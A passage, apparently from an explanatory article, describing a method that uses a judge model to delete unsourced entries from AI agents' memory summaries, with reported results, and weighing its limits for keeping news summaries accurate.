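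Their remedy is to check every summary before the agent uses it. The system splits the summary into entries, finds related passages in the stored record and asks a judge model whether each entry has a source in those passages or in the previous summary. It deletes entries without a source and leaves the rest unchanged. Across two benchmarks and two models, this raised the share of tasks the agent completed in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

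The gain would probably be smaller for news. Agents' summaries include plans and next steps, which the summarising model often makes up. The judge found no source for up to 68% of the "to do" entries, but for only 3.4% of exact details such as names and numbers, which are closer to the content of a news summary. The judge also wrongly rejected many entries, recognising only 64.2% of those that did have a source. Someone who reads only the summary can't recover a wrongly deleted entry, whereas an agent often can by rereading its instructions.

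A source also doesn't guarantee that an entry is correct. Min and Chen found that entries with a source were correct 92.2% of the time and those without one 90.6%. The sentence about the lorry would pass their check because both Tuesday's article and the previous summary contain it. For news, the system would also have to store the date of each report and check every claim against later reports. Zahn and Chana's alternative is to keep facts outside the summary, as separate records with their sources. A newsroom could then replace the £4.1 million estimate in one place when the council revised it. But the record for the lorry would have to include the police's "may have", and a person or a program would still have to recognise that Friday's report had overturned it.
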